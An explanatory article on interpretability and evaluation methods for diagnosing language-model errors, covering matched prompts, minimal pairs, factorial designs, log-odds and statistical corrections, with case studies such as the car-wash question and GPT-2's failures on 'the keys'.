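# Localising language-model failures to narrow learned associations or to broad internal mechanisms

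## What it means to locate the cause of a model's error

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Such models answer difficult questions well but still get some very easy ones wrong. Researchers want to know what inside the model causes these errors, because the same wrong answer can come from a quirk tied to one word or number, or from a way of processing text that will cause errors on many other questions. To find out, they compare prompts (the texts that users give to a model) that differ in one controlled respect, and the model's internal activity on those prompts.

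In a much-discussed example from February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a social media post in which four chat assistants all recommended walking.

One explanation is that the model has learned to link short distances with walking, so it answers "walk" when a short distance appears. That would be a **narrow association**, a learned link between a specific cue (a word, number, name or phrase pattern) and a response, which causes errors only where the cue occurs. The other explanation is that facts left unstated in the prompt, such as the need to bring the car, generally have too little influence on the model's answers. That would be a **broad mechanism**, an internal process that the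 model uses across many inputs and that can cause the same kind of error in all of them. The broad explanation has more than one version. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, ask whether the model lacks the everyday knowledge, or has it but is less influenced by it when the prompt contains a conspicuous number.

Both explanations fit the model's answer to the original question, so only changed versions of the question can separate them. Rewording it is a partial test. If "wash my car" becomes "have my vehicle cleaned" and the distance stays at 50 metres, both explanations still predict that the model will answer "walk". If the error goes away, the cue was probably the wording and not the distance.

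Testing the model at new distances does little to distinguish a narrow association from a broad mechanism. If the model has learned to link short distances to walking, the error should disappear at 5 kilometres. But it should also disappear if the unstated fact has no influence on the model, because the model would then answer from the distance alone and say "drive", correctly but for the wrong reason. Deleting the distance is a better test. The narrow association then has no cue and should cause no error. Under the broad mechanism, the fact about the car stays as weak as before, so anything else in the prompt that favours walking can still decide the answer.

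The best way to separate the explanations is to test the model on new tasks that leave out the suspected cue. A question about a petrol station 50 metres away would not separate them, because it combines a short distance with the same unstated fact. Li and colleagues mention a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. Wu and colleagues describe someone carrying water in a slotted spoon and someone offering a photograph of banknotes as payment. If the cause is a link between short distances and walking, the model should have no trouble with any of these tasks, whereas if it is a general weakness with unstated facts, the model should make errors in all of them, though not necessarily at the same rate.

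### The parts of a transformer

The explanations so far concern only the model's inputs and outputs. Testing them inside the model requires some knowledge of its parts. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that first splits text into **tokens**, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Each token position has its own **residual stream**, a vector (a list of numbers) to which every layer adds its output. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, and thousands in larger models.

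Two kinds of layer add vectors to the residual stream. An attention layer contains several **attention heads**, which carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the residual stream. A **feed-forward layer** works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activity level *a*, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector *v*. The layer's output is the sum *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … over all its neurons. After the last layer, the output layer turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. A **component** is any part that researchers can measure or alter separately, whether a head, a feed-forward layer or a single neuron.

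Research on these components often uses a few common tools. A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activity. **Ablation** removes or neutralises a component's output to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The **logit lens** passes activity from an intermediate layer directly through the output layer, giving scores over the vocabulary as if the network ended at that intermediate layer. A **sparse-autoencoder feature** is a direction in the model's activity, found by a separately trained network, that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning.

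Probes and features alone show only that information is present. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, for example, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) could read from two models' activity whether an unstated requirement applied, but the strength of that signal was only weakly related to the answer. Researchers have to intervene to get evidence about causes, either by ablation or by activation patching, which copies activity from one prompt's run into another's.

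### How many inputs fail, and how general the component is

A narrow cause can produce errors on many inputs, and a faulty general process can produce errors on only a few, so the spread of an error does not establish how broad its cause is.

Arithmetic is a good example of a broad pattern produced by narrow associations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four openly available models short calculations such as "226 − 68 =" and searched for the components that produced the answers. In Llama 3 8B, the model they describe in most detail, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, 1.5% of the total, are enough to account for most of the model's performance. One of these neurons is active on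 subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number, and none carries out subtraction as a procedure.

Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91% of the most influential neurons into rules of this sort. When they ablated all the neurons belonging to one rule, accuracy on the calculations that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. For most rules, accuracy fell less on other calculations. Each rule is close to a narrow association, although its cue is a numerical pattern rather than a particular number.

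The model's mistakes are spread over many different calculations, and someone who saw only a list of them might well infer a single defective subtraction process. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct calculations with 50 incorrect ones. If anything, more rules applied to the incorrect calculations, but the neurons that implement those rules together boosted the right answer slightly less. The difference and the sample are both small, so there is less evidence for the explanation of the errors than for that of the correct answers.

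A general component can also fail on one unusual kind of input. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why a model that should repeat a single word many times drifts into unrelated text. They attribute the failure to a process that operates on every text, in which transformers tend to give the first token a disproportionate share of attention. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink and think it helps models produce fluent output.

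In LLaMA-2 7B, the attention sink begins in the first attention layer, where heads favour tokens other than the current one. At the first position they can attend only to the token itself, so the result differs clearly from the result at every later position. A neuron in an early feed-forward layer responds to that difference by adding very large values to the first position, and these attract attention in the layers above. If the text is one word repeated a thousand times, the heads average over identical tokens, and the average is almost the same as for a token standing alone. The neuron therefore adds large values to the repeated tokens too, and the model's output goes wrong. When Yona and colleagues set the responsible neurons to zero, the large values shrank at both the first token and the repeated ones.

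The number of repetitions needed to trigger this error ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1 7B to 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and some words, such as "dust", did not trigger it in LLaMA-2. So a component that affects every text the model processes causes an error that ordinary users will hardly ever see.

Even when errors cluster on a single phrase, a component that matches the phrase may not be the cause. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts that required it to identify the recipient in a sentence with two names (after "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to", the answer is "Anna"). When the object was "the keys", the model failed on 75 to 93% of prompts, depending on the random seed, compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. A sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was on average 56 times more active on the failed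 prompts, but ablating it gave no evidence that it caused the failures, and with another seed a different feature ranked first. The component that links the phrase to the errors remains unidentified.

### A difference of degree

Narrow associations and broad mechanisms are the ends of a scale. The cue in the car-wash question might be the exact phrase "50 meters", any short distance, or any stated consideration that is easy to compare, such as a price or a waiting time. Each of these cues covers more prompts than the one before, and an association with the broadest is hard to distinguish from a general tendency for stated considerations to outweigh unstated facts. Calling an error narrow therefore means little without specifying the cue and the range of prompts it covers.

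Components also vary in how general they are. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find attention heads whose output describes the task at hand, such as "opposite" when the prompt asks for an antonym. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few worked examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head needed only one fitting word among its top ten on at least a tenth of the prompts. Still, the overlap shows that different wordings use much of the same mechanism. The same head can also serve different tasks. One head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produces words for "cities" on questions about capitals and words for "companies" on questions about manufacturers. It is more general than a link to one word, but far less general than the neuron behind the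 attention sink.

An error may also need both a cue and a general process. Asked which company produces the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, a model may answer with the film's title instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to a signal from the task heads that is too weak to overcome the strong association between the car and the film. Neither part is enough to cause the error by itself, since a stronger task signal would yield the right answer despite the association, and a weak signal might be enough without the association. The car-wash error seems to have a similar structure, at least in its outward behaviour. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues found that distance and the unstated requirement make roughly separate contributions to the answer, so the outcome depends on their balance. Such errors can't be classified as simply narrow or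 broad, so it is more useful to measure how much each part contributes.

### Predicting and correcting errors

Locating the cause of an error helps predict where else a model will fail. If the cause is a narrow association, the prompts at risk are those that contain the cue, and a developer can search for them. If the cause is a broad mechanism, that search gives false reassurance, because a model could pass every test about short distances and still send someone to a copy shop that cannot certify their document. If people mistake a narrow association for a broad mechanism, they may stop trusting the model with a whole class of tasks because of one phrase that triggers errors.

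Where the cause lies also matters for corrections. Weakening a link between short distances and walking should fix the car-wash error if that link is the whole cause, and should have no effect on the copy-shop case. What else a correction may damage depends on how general the altered component is. Yona and colleagues altered a neuron that is active on every text, so they had to check for side effects. Their correction leaves the first position unchanged and holds the neuron at its ordinary level everywhere else. Across five benchmarks and three models, scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 points. They demonstrate the repair on examples but do not give a success rate. Although the component is general, a local correction was possible because the model does not need the neuron's large values after the first position to process ordinary text.

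Arithmetic has no such single place to edit. Each answer depends on several unrelated rules carried by many neurons, so editing any one rule is unlikely to fix arithmetic in general. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and to the network's design. Prompt changes are easier to try, but their effects are harder to interpret. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised one model's accuracy on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% with instructions that make it write out the goal before answering. A gain on one question cannot show whether the instructions reduced the influence of the short distance or gave unstated facts more influence in general.

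## Designing matched prompts and calculating what an error depends on

**Matched prompts** are two or more prompts that differ in only one controlled respect. A pair with the smallest possible difference is a **minimal pair**. If a model reliably fails on one matched prompt and reliably succeeds on another, the difference between them contributed to the failure. Most of the work is keeping the difference small and working out which of several changes the error depends on.

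### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" differ only in the verb ending, so anyone who accepts one and rejects the other must be sensitive to agreement between subject and verb. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses minimal pairs to test language models. It covers 67 grammatical contrasts with 1,000 pairs each. A program generated the pairs from templates written by linguists. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

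The matching matters because the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Without it, a model could give the acceptable sentence a higher probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. The templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are then equally odd, so the oddness can't explain why one gets a higher probability. Twenty people also judged five *BLiMP* pairs from each contrast, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of them. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for their low structural variety and implausible meanings. These faults don't invalidate the comparison within a pair, but they make it less certain that the result applies to ordinary text.

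In most tasks, both prompts are good English but have different right answers. For these, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits to existing test items that usually changed the right answer. In a question about the order of events, for example, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked". An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. On ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

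The drop occurs because many datasets have gaps that let narrow associations succeed. In one collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" often appears where the sentences contradict each other and almost never where one follows from the other. A model that links "cat" with contradiction will do well on that test without comparing the sentences.

Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without consulting a model's answers, since edits chosen because they make one model fail will mostly reflect that model's quirks. They also point out that a contrast set can only give negative evidence. It can show that a model fails near a given prompt, but a perfect score does not prove that the model is right on every variation, because nobody can write them all. The same limit applies to locating errors, since a model that passes every word swap may still have learned an association with an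 untested word.

### Five ways to change a prompt

The most direct test of a narrow association is to replace the suspected word and keep the sentence structure the same. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested GPT-2 small with four sentence templates and eight objects. Each template's accuracy was within 4 points of the overall rate. Seven of the objects had failure rates of 0 to 16%, far below the rate for "the keys". So neither the templates nor the task, which is the same for every object, can explain the failures on "the keys". If the errors had continued after the swap, the phrase would not have been necessary for them. However, a word swap does not show which of the word's many properties matters.

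Researchers can also keep a prompt's structure and change its meaning. A **syntactic template** is a sentence pattern defined by its sequence of parts of speech. "The nurse praised the tired driver" and "The judge ignored the old painter" have the same template. If a model's answer depends on what a sentence means, replacing a word with its opposite should affect the answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tests this on OLMo-2, a family of openly available models. On prompts from the domain where a template had appeared in training, the 13-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions gave the expected completion 92% of the time with synonyms and 92% with antonyms. Its answers therefore did not depend on the reversed part of the meaning, but the model could still be relying on either the template or the words that stayed the same.

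Changing a prompt's sentence structure while keeping its meaning directly tests whether the template causes the error. If the error survives several rewordings, no single sentence pattern can be the cause. Li and colleagues put the car-wash question in six phrasings, and six of seven open models favoured walking in all of them. If the error disappears, the conclusion is less certain, because changing the structure nearly always changes other things too. Turning "The dog chased the cat" into "The cat was chased by the dog" adds two words and reverses the order of the nouns.

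A fourth design removes the fact that should decide the answer. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card does not need the car there, so walking is now right. A model that took account of the car will change its answer from "drive" to "walk". A model that treats driving as the safe choice will say "drive" both times, and its correct answer to the original question was no evidence of reasoning. Li and colleagues measure this with **selectivity**:

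*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R)

Here *p*(A) is how often the model chooses the constrained action (driving) when the constraint is active, and *p*(R) is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is removed. *p*(R) measures **over-activation**, applying the constraint where it does not hold, and 1 − *p*(A) measures **under-activation**, failing to apply it where it does. A model that always says "drive" has *p*(A) = *p*(R) = 1, and one that always says "walk" has *p*(A) = *p*(R) = 0, so both have a selectivity of 0. Comparing the two rates can therefore rule out a constant preference, which accuracy on the original question cannot do.

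The last design uses an irrelevant clause as a control. To test whether a model would use a missing fact if it had it, researchers add a clause that states the fact. But the clause also makes the prompt longer and mentions an object again, and either change could affect the answer. They therefore write a second prompt with an irrelevant clause of equal length in the same place, which makes the same changes without stating the fact. In one scenario, Li and colleagues compare "the couch is far too heavy to carry" with "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". Any difference between the answers should come from what the clauses state.

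The irrelevant clause has to be a close match, or it can lower accuracy by itself. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues automatically assigned neutral filler sentences of similar length. GPT-5.4 answered 82% of the original prompts correctly, 72% of those with filler and 94% of those that stated the fact. Stating the fact therefore seems to raise accuracy by 22 points relative to the filler prompts, but by only 12 relative to the originals. When the group later wrote a matching clause for each scenario, adding it changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points for any of ten models.

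### Building and validating CORE-100

Those later scenarios make up CORE-100, the test set in *The Model Says Walk*, and its construction is a good template for other test sets. Each of the 100 scenarios offers a choice between an action that meets an unstated requirement and an easier one that a conspicuous cue favours. Each scenario has four versions. In the active version, the requirement applies. In the removed version, one edit removes the requirement, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", which is light enough to carry. Of the other two versions, one adds a clause that states the requirement and the other adds a matching irrelevant clause. All four versions have the same goal, question and answer options.

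Li and colleagues drafted the texts with the help of a language model, but people decided the right answers. For each version, five raters chose an action, or "both", "depends" or "neither", and rated their own confidence and the naturalness of the text from 1 to 5. No rater saw two versions of the same scenario within a round, because someone who has just read about the couch can guess what the lamp is for. Two auditors read the active and removed versions side by side and judged whether anything except the intended fact had changed.

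The group fixed its rules for keeping a scenario before it tested any model. At least four of the five raters had to agree on the action, and no more than one could abstain. Mean confidence had to reach 3.5 and mean naturalness 3.0, and both auditors had to approve the pair. The plan originally set the naturalness threshold at 4.0, but Li and colleagues lowered it after finding that even the unedited texts averaged only 3.96 and that 4.0 would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. The change is unlikely to have favoured a particular result, because it was based on human ratings and not model answers. It does mean that some of the texts read a little stiffly.

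Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 passed. Of the 41 rejected, 17 failed the final round of rating, and 15 failed again after the single permitted rewrite. Six had requirements that people could reasonably dispute or that hold only some of the time, and three had premises that no edit could repair. One rejected scenario assumed that a jewellery shop would not replace a watch battery, which many do. If it had stayed in, a sensible answer would have counted as an error and perhaps as evidence of a faulty mechanism. On the scenarios that passed, raters chose the constrained action 96.5% of the time when the requirement applied and 9.8% of the time when it did not. These figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the same ratings decided which scenarios to keep.

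The group's earlier test set, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, matches its prompts much less closely. In one pair, the first version describes a person who needs a clean car for a road trip tomorrow, and the second describes a person collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. Only the first mentions the speaker's apartment. Li and colleagues call a pair minimal if its versions differ by at most two words in length and have a character similarity of at least 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 100 pairs in CORE-100 met both conditions, but only 4 of 100 audited pairs from the earlier set did. The average difference in length was 10.2 words in the earlier set and 0.25 in the new one.

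Looser pairs may have led to a different diagnosis. Using scenarios from the earlier benchmark, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* classified GPT-OSS-120B as under-activating because it missed 31% of constraints and wrongly applied 13%. On CORE-100, the model missed 13% and wrongly applied 24%. The answer format and scoring also changed between the two tests, so the looser pairs may not account for the whole reversal.

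### What else changes with a word

Even replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes more than whether the object is too heavy to carry. A model could pass that pair just by linking the word "couch" with one of the options. Such a link could explain a pass on any single pair, but not good results on 100 scenarios with different edits. A new word also differs from the old one in at least four other ways.

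Word frequency is one factor that can confound comparisons between prompts. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated the *BLiMP* contrasts with common, rare and very rare words. Rare words made whole sentences much less probable but only slightly reduced the preference for the grammatical sentence. Comparing the raw probability of a sentence containing a common word with that of one containing a rare word will therefore mostly measure rarity.

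Rare words also tend to split into more tokens, so using one can lengthen the prompt and shift later words to new positions even when the number of words stays the same. This complicates any comparison of internal activity. *BLiMP* counts length in vocabulary entries, so it treats "visit" and "drop by" as equally long. White and Arase repeated their main comparison on sentences with matching token counts for each model, and the small decline in accuracy remained.

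Using rarer words also changes how plausible a sentence is. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 18% of the pairs from sentences with common words and 86% of those from sentences with the rarest words. On grammatical contrasts where models did worse with rare words, three native speakers also had more difficulty, answering "cannot decide" 16% of the time for common words and 33% for the rarest. Some apparent model failures may therefore come from unclear prompts.

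Finally, a word's second meaning, such as that of "keys" in encryption, might confuse GPT-2. The results for the eight objects can't establish this, because only one of them was "the keys", and it also differs from the others in frequency and in the words that usually follow it. Testing the idea would require several words with a distracting second meaning and several without, matched on frequency and token count.

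No replacement word can avoid all these side effects, so it is better to use several that differ from the original in different ways. If the error disappears whether the replacement is common or rare, short or long, neither frequency nor length is likely to be the reason.

### Crossing two changes

A set of minimal pairs can still leave two explanations open, because each pair tests one change in one setting. Testing all four combinations of two changes solves this.

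In an invented example, a model reads "The student was paid by the landlord" and is asked who received the money. It often answers "the landlord". The model may have learned a narrow association between landlords and receiving money. Or it may have a broad mechanism that tends to treat the first noun in a sentence as the person who acts, which would cause errors on passive sentences in general. To separate these explanations, a researcher replaces "landlord" with "neighbour", and also changes the passive sentence to the active "The landlord paid the student". Using neither change, each change alone, and both together gives four kinds of prompt. The researcher writes 100 of each, varying the students, sums and occasions.

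Failure rates need converting before they can be compared. The **log-odds** of an outcome are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its alternative. For a failure rate *p*, they are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the log-odds of failure for landlord/passive, neighbour/passive, landlord/active and neighbour/active. Then:

- average effect of the word = ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)) / 2
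- average effect of the structure = ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)) / 2
- interaction = (*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)

The **interaction** is how much the effect of one change differs when the other is also present. It is zero if changing the word has the same effect in passive and active sentences.

Suppose the four failure rates are 60%, 10%, 58% and 9%. Their log-odds are 0.405, −2.197, 0.323 and −2.314. Using "landlord" instead of "neighbour" raises the log-odds by 2.60 in passive sentences and by 2.64 in active ones. The average effect is 2.62, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 14. The interaction is close to zero because the two effects are nearly equal. The table compares this result with two others that start from the same 60%.

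| Invented result | Landlord, passive | Neighbour, passive | Landlord, active | Neighbour, active | Word effect | Structure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error follows the word | 60% | 10% | 58% | 9% | 2.62 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Error follows the structure | 60% | 55% | 12% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Error needs both | 60% | 10% | 12% | 9% | 1.46 | 1.26 | 2.28 |

A researcher who tested only the two passive prompts would find error rates of 60 and 10% whether the error depends on the word alone or on both the word and the structure. With only the two landlord prompts, rates of 60 and 12% could mean that the error depends on the structure alone or on both. The researcher needs all four kinds of prompt to tell the three possibilities apart.

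When the error needs both "landlord" and the passive, the average effects are misleading. "Landlord" raises the log-odds by 2.60 in passive sentences but by only 0.32 in active ones, so it has little effect without the passive. The averages, 1.46 for "landlord" and 1.26 for the passive, make them look like two moderate causes that work independently. The result has at least two possible explanations. The passive may make the model less reliable at identifying who paid whom, so that an association with landlords can decide the answer. Or the model may have learned an association with the whole phrase "paid by the landlord", which would be narrower than the one the researcher started with. Testing other passive sentences about landlords would help distinguish these explanations.

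An error that follows "landlord" may also follow "bank" and "tax office", in which case the cue is a class of recipients rather than one word. The calculation only shows what the error depends on among the options the researcher included.

Studies of grammar in language models have used the same calculation for years. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) applied it to sentences such as "I know what the guest ate yesterday", where "what" stands for the missing object of "ate". The question word and the later gap each require the other. Including or omitting each gives four sentences. If the two interact in their effect on how unexpected the words after the gap are to the model, the model has connected them.

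An interaction combines four numbers into one, however, and most of it may come from a single condition, as *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out, so it is safer to report the separate effects as well. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) does this for GPT-2 on sentences with up to two gaps. Adding a question word made the sentence less surprising by 2.61 and 3.50 bits in the two arrangements where grammar allows one, and more surprising by 1.32 and 4.22 bits in the two where it does not. All four effects have the right sign, but the weakest is less than a third of the strongest, which a combined score would hide. The design can also include more than two factors. For example, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) treats the choice of model as another factor, which makes it possible to test whether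 a wording has the same effect on each model.

### Why the scale matters

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale used to measure failure. Suppose a word raises the failure rate from 5 to 20% in one structure and from 50 to 83% in another. The increases are 15 and 33 percentage points, so the word seems more than twice as harmful in the second structure. But going from 5 to 20% changes the odds from 1 failure per 19 successes to 1 per 4, a factor of 4.75, and the same factor raises a 50% failure rate to just under 83%. In log-odds both increases are about 1.6, so there is essentially no interaction on that scale.

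Log-odds suit language models because the log-odds between two answers equal the difference between the scores that the output layer gives them. If a component adds the same amount to the wrong answer's score in every prompt, it shifts the log-odds by that amount. The same shift changes the wrong answer's probability a great deal when the two answers are evenly matched and very little when one is almost certain, so someone who looked only at probabilities might wrongly infer that the component works differently in different prompts. When failure rates are averaged over many prompts, their log-odds shift by only approximately that amount, because the prompts start with different log-odds.

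Log-odds are infinite at a rate of 0 or 100%, and near those rates one or two answers can change them a lot. A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to each group before calculating. Selectivity avoids the problem because it subtracts percentages, which is useful for models that never miss a constraint, but differences near 0 or 100% look smaller than they would in log-odds. An interaction is more convincing if it appears on both scales. It does in the invented result where the error needs both the word and a passive sentence, with the word adding 50 percentage points in passive sentences and 3 in active ones.

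### Counting prompts and not answers

Most language models generate text partly at random, so researchers often run the same prompt many times. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but they add much less information about how it responds to other prompts.

A model that always fails six of ten prompts and always passes the other four has a failure rate of 60% over 1,000 answers, 100 to each prompt. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. But the researcher has tested only ten prompts, so the margin for prompts of this kind in general is about 30 points.

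Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, deals with this by resampling. The study collected 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts that forbade a model to use a certain word, 40,000 answers in all. To find the margin of error, Rana drew 2,500 prompts at random from the set, allowing repeats, and kept the 16 answers to each prompt together. He repeated the calculation on 1,000 such draws and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Li and colleagues resampled whole scenarios in the same way, which is essential for matched prompts because all versions of a scenario share most of their text and tend to be easy or hard together.

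Estimating an interaction precisely takes more prompts than estimating an average effect. In the invented case where the error follows the word, with 100 independent prompts of each kind, the average word effect is 2.62 ± 0.55 and the interaction is −0.03 ± 1.1. These data show that the word matters a great deal, but they are compatible with an interaction of about 1 in either direction. The margin for the interaction is always twice that for the average effect, and halving it takes four times as many prompts. Finding no significant interaction in a few dozen prompts therefore does not show that the two causes act separately.

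### Correcting for many tests

Researchers who compare a model's internal activity on failed and successful prompts often run thousands of tests at once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,200 of them would seem related to failure even if none was.

Li and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 12 planned comparisons of prompting methods. The correction ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one less than the number of tests, and so on, until one fails. Three comparisons had p-values under 0.05. The smallest, 0.0032, was below 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and passed. The next, 0.0102, was above 0.05/11, or 0.0045, so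 the procedure stopped with one confirmed effect.

In the GPT-2 study, 146 features remained significant after the correction, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But the correction does not rule out a shared cause. Any feature that responds to the phrase "the keys" will be more active on failed prompts, whether or not it contributes to the failures.

### Looking for the same sign in successes

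Researchers often find a feature that most failed prompts share, but it is informative only if it is less common in successful prompts. In Rana's study, one proposed sign of failure was the model paying more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" just before answering. This happened in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. Observing it therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 0.90/0.93, or 0.97, so it provides almost no evidence that naming a word prompts the model to say it.

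A second sign, that the instruction not to use the word made it more probable, did better. It appeared in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so seeing it roughly doubles the odds of a failure. Part of the difference follows from defining a failure as the model producing the word, which is more likely when the word's probability is high. The sign is also absent from 73% of failures, so it can't be the general explanation.

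Researchers should also compare failures and successes on equally difficult prompts. Without the instruction, the forbidden word had an average probability of 0.80 on the prompts that failed and 0.39 on those that succeeded. Anything associated with an obvious answer would therefore be more common among the failures. Rana grouped the prompts into bands by that initial probability and compared failures with successes within each band.

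The GPT-2 study shows why this step matters. The feature for cryptographic keys was active in 42 of 61 failures and only 3 of 239 successes, a far larger difference than for either of Rana's signs. But 45 of the 300 prompts contained "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those and succeeded on 3. These counts match the feature's, so it appears to have been active whenever the phrase was present. Among prompts with the same phrase, it does not distinguish failures from successes.

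## Errors that depend on a particular word or number

If changing one word in a prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one, the error depends on that word. It is much harder to find out how the model's processing of the word produces the error. Researchers have proposed internal causes for several well-known errors of this kind, but the evidence for those causes is usually weaker than the evidence that the word matters.

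### GPT-2 small and "the keys"

GPT-2 small, for example, has trouble with the phrase "the keys". On the 300 sentences about giving in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, it failed on 42 of the 45 with "the keys" and on 19 of the 255 with any other object, so the odds of failure were about 174 times as high with "the keys".

The difference appeared in all five test sets, each generated with a different random seed, and the model failed on "the keys" 85% of the time on average. Its overall accuracy of about 80% hides this high failure rate on a single object. The objects come from the original research on this task, and later work has treated them as interchangeable.

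The first explanation was that GPT-2 confuses two kinds of key. The phrase activates the "cryptographic keys" feature, which interferes with choosing the right name. Of all the features tested, this one had the strongest statistical link to failure. Its mean activity on failed prompts was 2.93 standard deviations above its mean on successful ones. The study then checked this explanation in three ways.

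In the most important test, an ablation, the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token position just before layer 8. If the feature was causing the failures, accuracy on the 45 prompts should have risen towards the rate for the other objects. It fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two, and accuracy on the other 255 prompts stayed the same. So this feature does not cause the failures by itself at this layer. Several features acting together or something in an earlier layer might cause them.

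The second check compared the features with the raw activity they are computed from, the 768 numbers of the residual stream. The researchers trained classifiers to predict failure and scored each by how often it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "cryptographic keys" feature alone scored 0.839, the 100 features most strongly linked to failure scored 0.927, and the raw activity scored 0.929. The features have readable labels, but they predict failure no better than the raw activity. Most of the predictive power probably comes from detecting the word "keys", which any of these classifiers could do.

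In the third check, the feature came first under only one of the five seeds. The three features that replaced it were all in the top five of the original run, with differences of 2.78 to 2.90 standard deviations. These values are so close that small changes in the sample can reorder the features, which makes the result less damaging than it sounds. Still, we can't use the ranking to identify one feature as the cause.

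The study's method made a result like this likely because it averaged each feature's activity over the last three tokens of the prompt. In a sentence ending "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the average favours features that merely respond to the word "keys". When the researchers left out the 45 prompts with "the keys", the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. The original ranking therefore does little to explain why GPT-2 failed on the other 19 prompts.

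A simpler explanation, unrelated to cryptography, is that GPT-2 is just continuing a common phrase. "The keys to" often comes before "the", as in "the keys to the house". The study counted any first word other than the recipient's name as a failure, so "the" would count as one even though GPT-2 might still give the right name a higher score than the wrong one. The study released the model's predictions, so this explanation would be easy to check. If it is right, the failure is a narrow association with the phrase "the keys to", and the model's process for tracking who gave what to whom may be working normally.

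### Rare words and grammatical knowledge

A familiar word causes the error in the example of "the keys". Models can also fail because they know too little about a word, and these errors are easy to mistake for a weakness in grammar.

White and Arase built FreqBLiMP, published in September 2026, to find out which grammatical contrasts language models still get right when the words are rare. They kept *BLiMP*'s contrasts and replaced only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each contrast, they generated 1,000 sentence pairs in each of three frequency bands. Words in the most common band occur at least three times per million words of text, and those in the rarest band occur at most about once per six million.

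*BLiMP*'s vocabulary was too small for this, so the researchers added thousands of words from dictionaries and other databases. Each word needed labels for the grammatical properties its template required, such as whether a noun refers to a person or a thing, or whether a verb can take an object. For some constructions, the researchers chose the verbs by hand.

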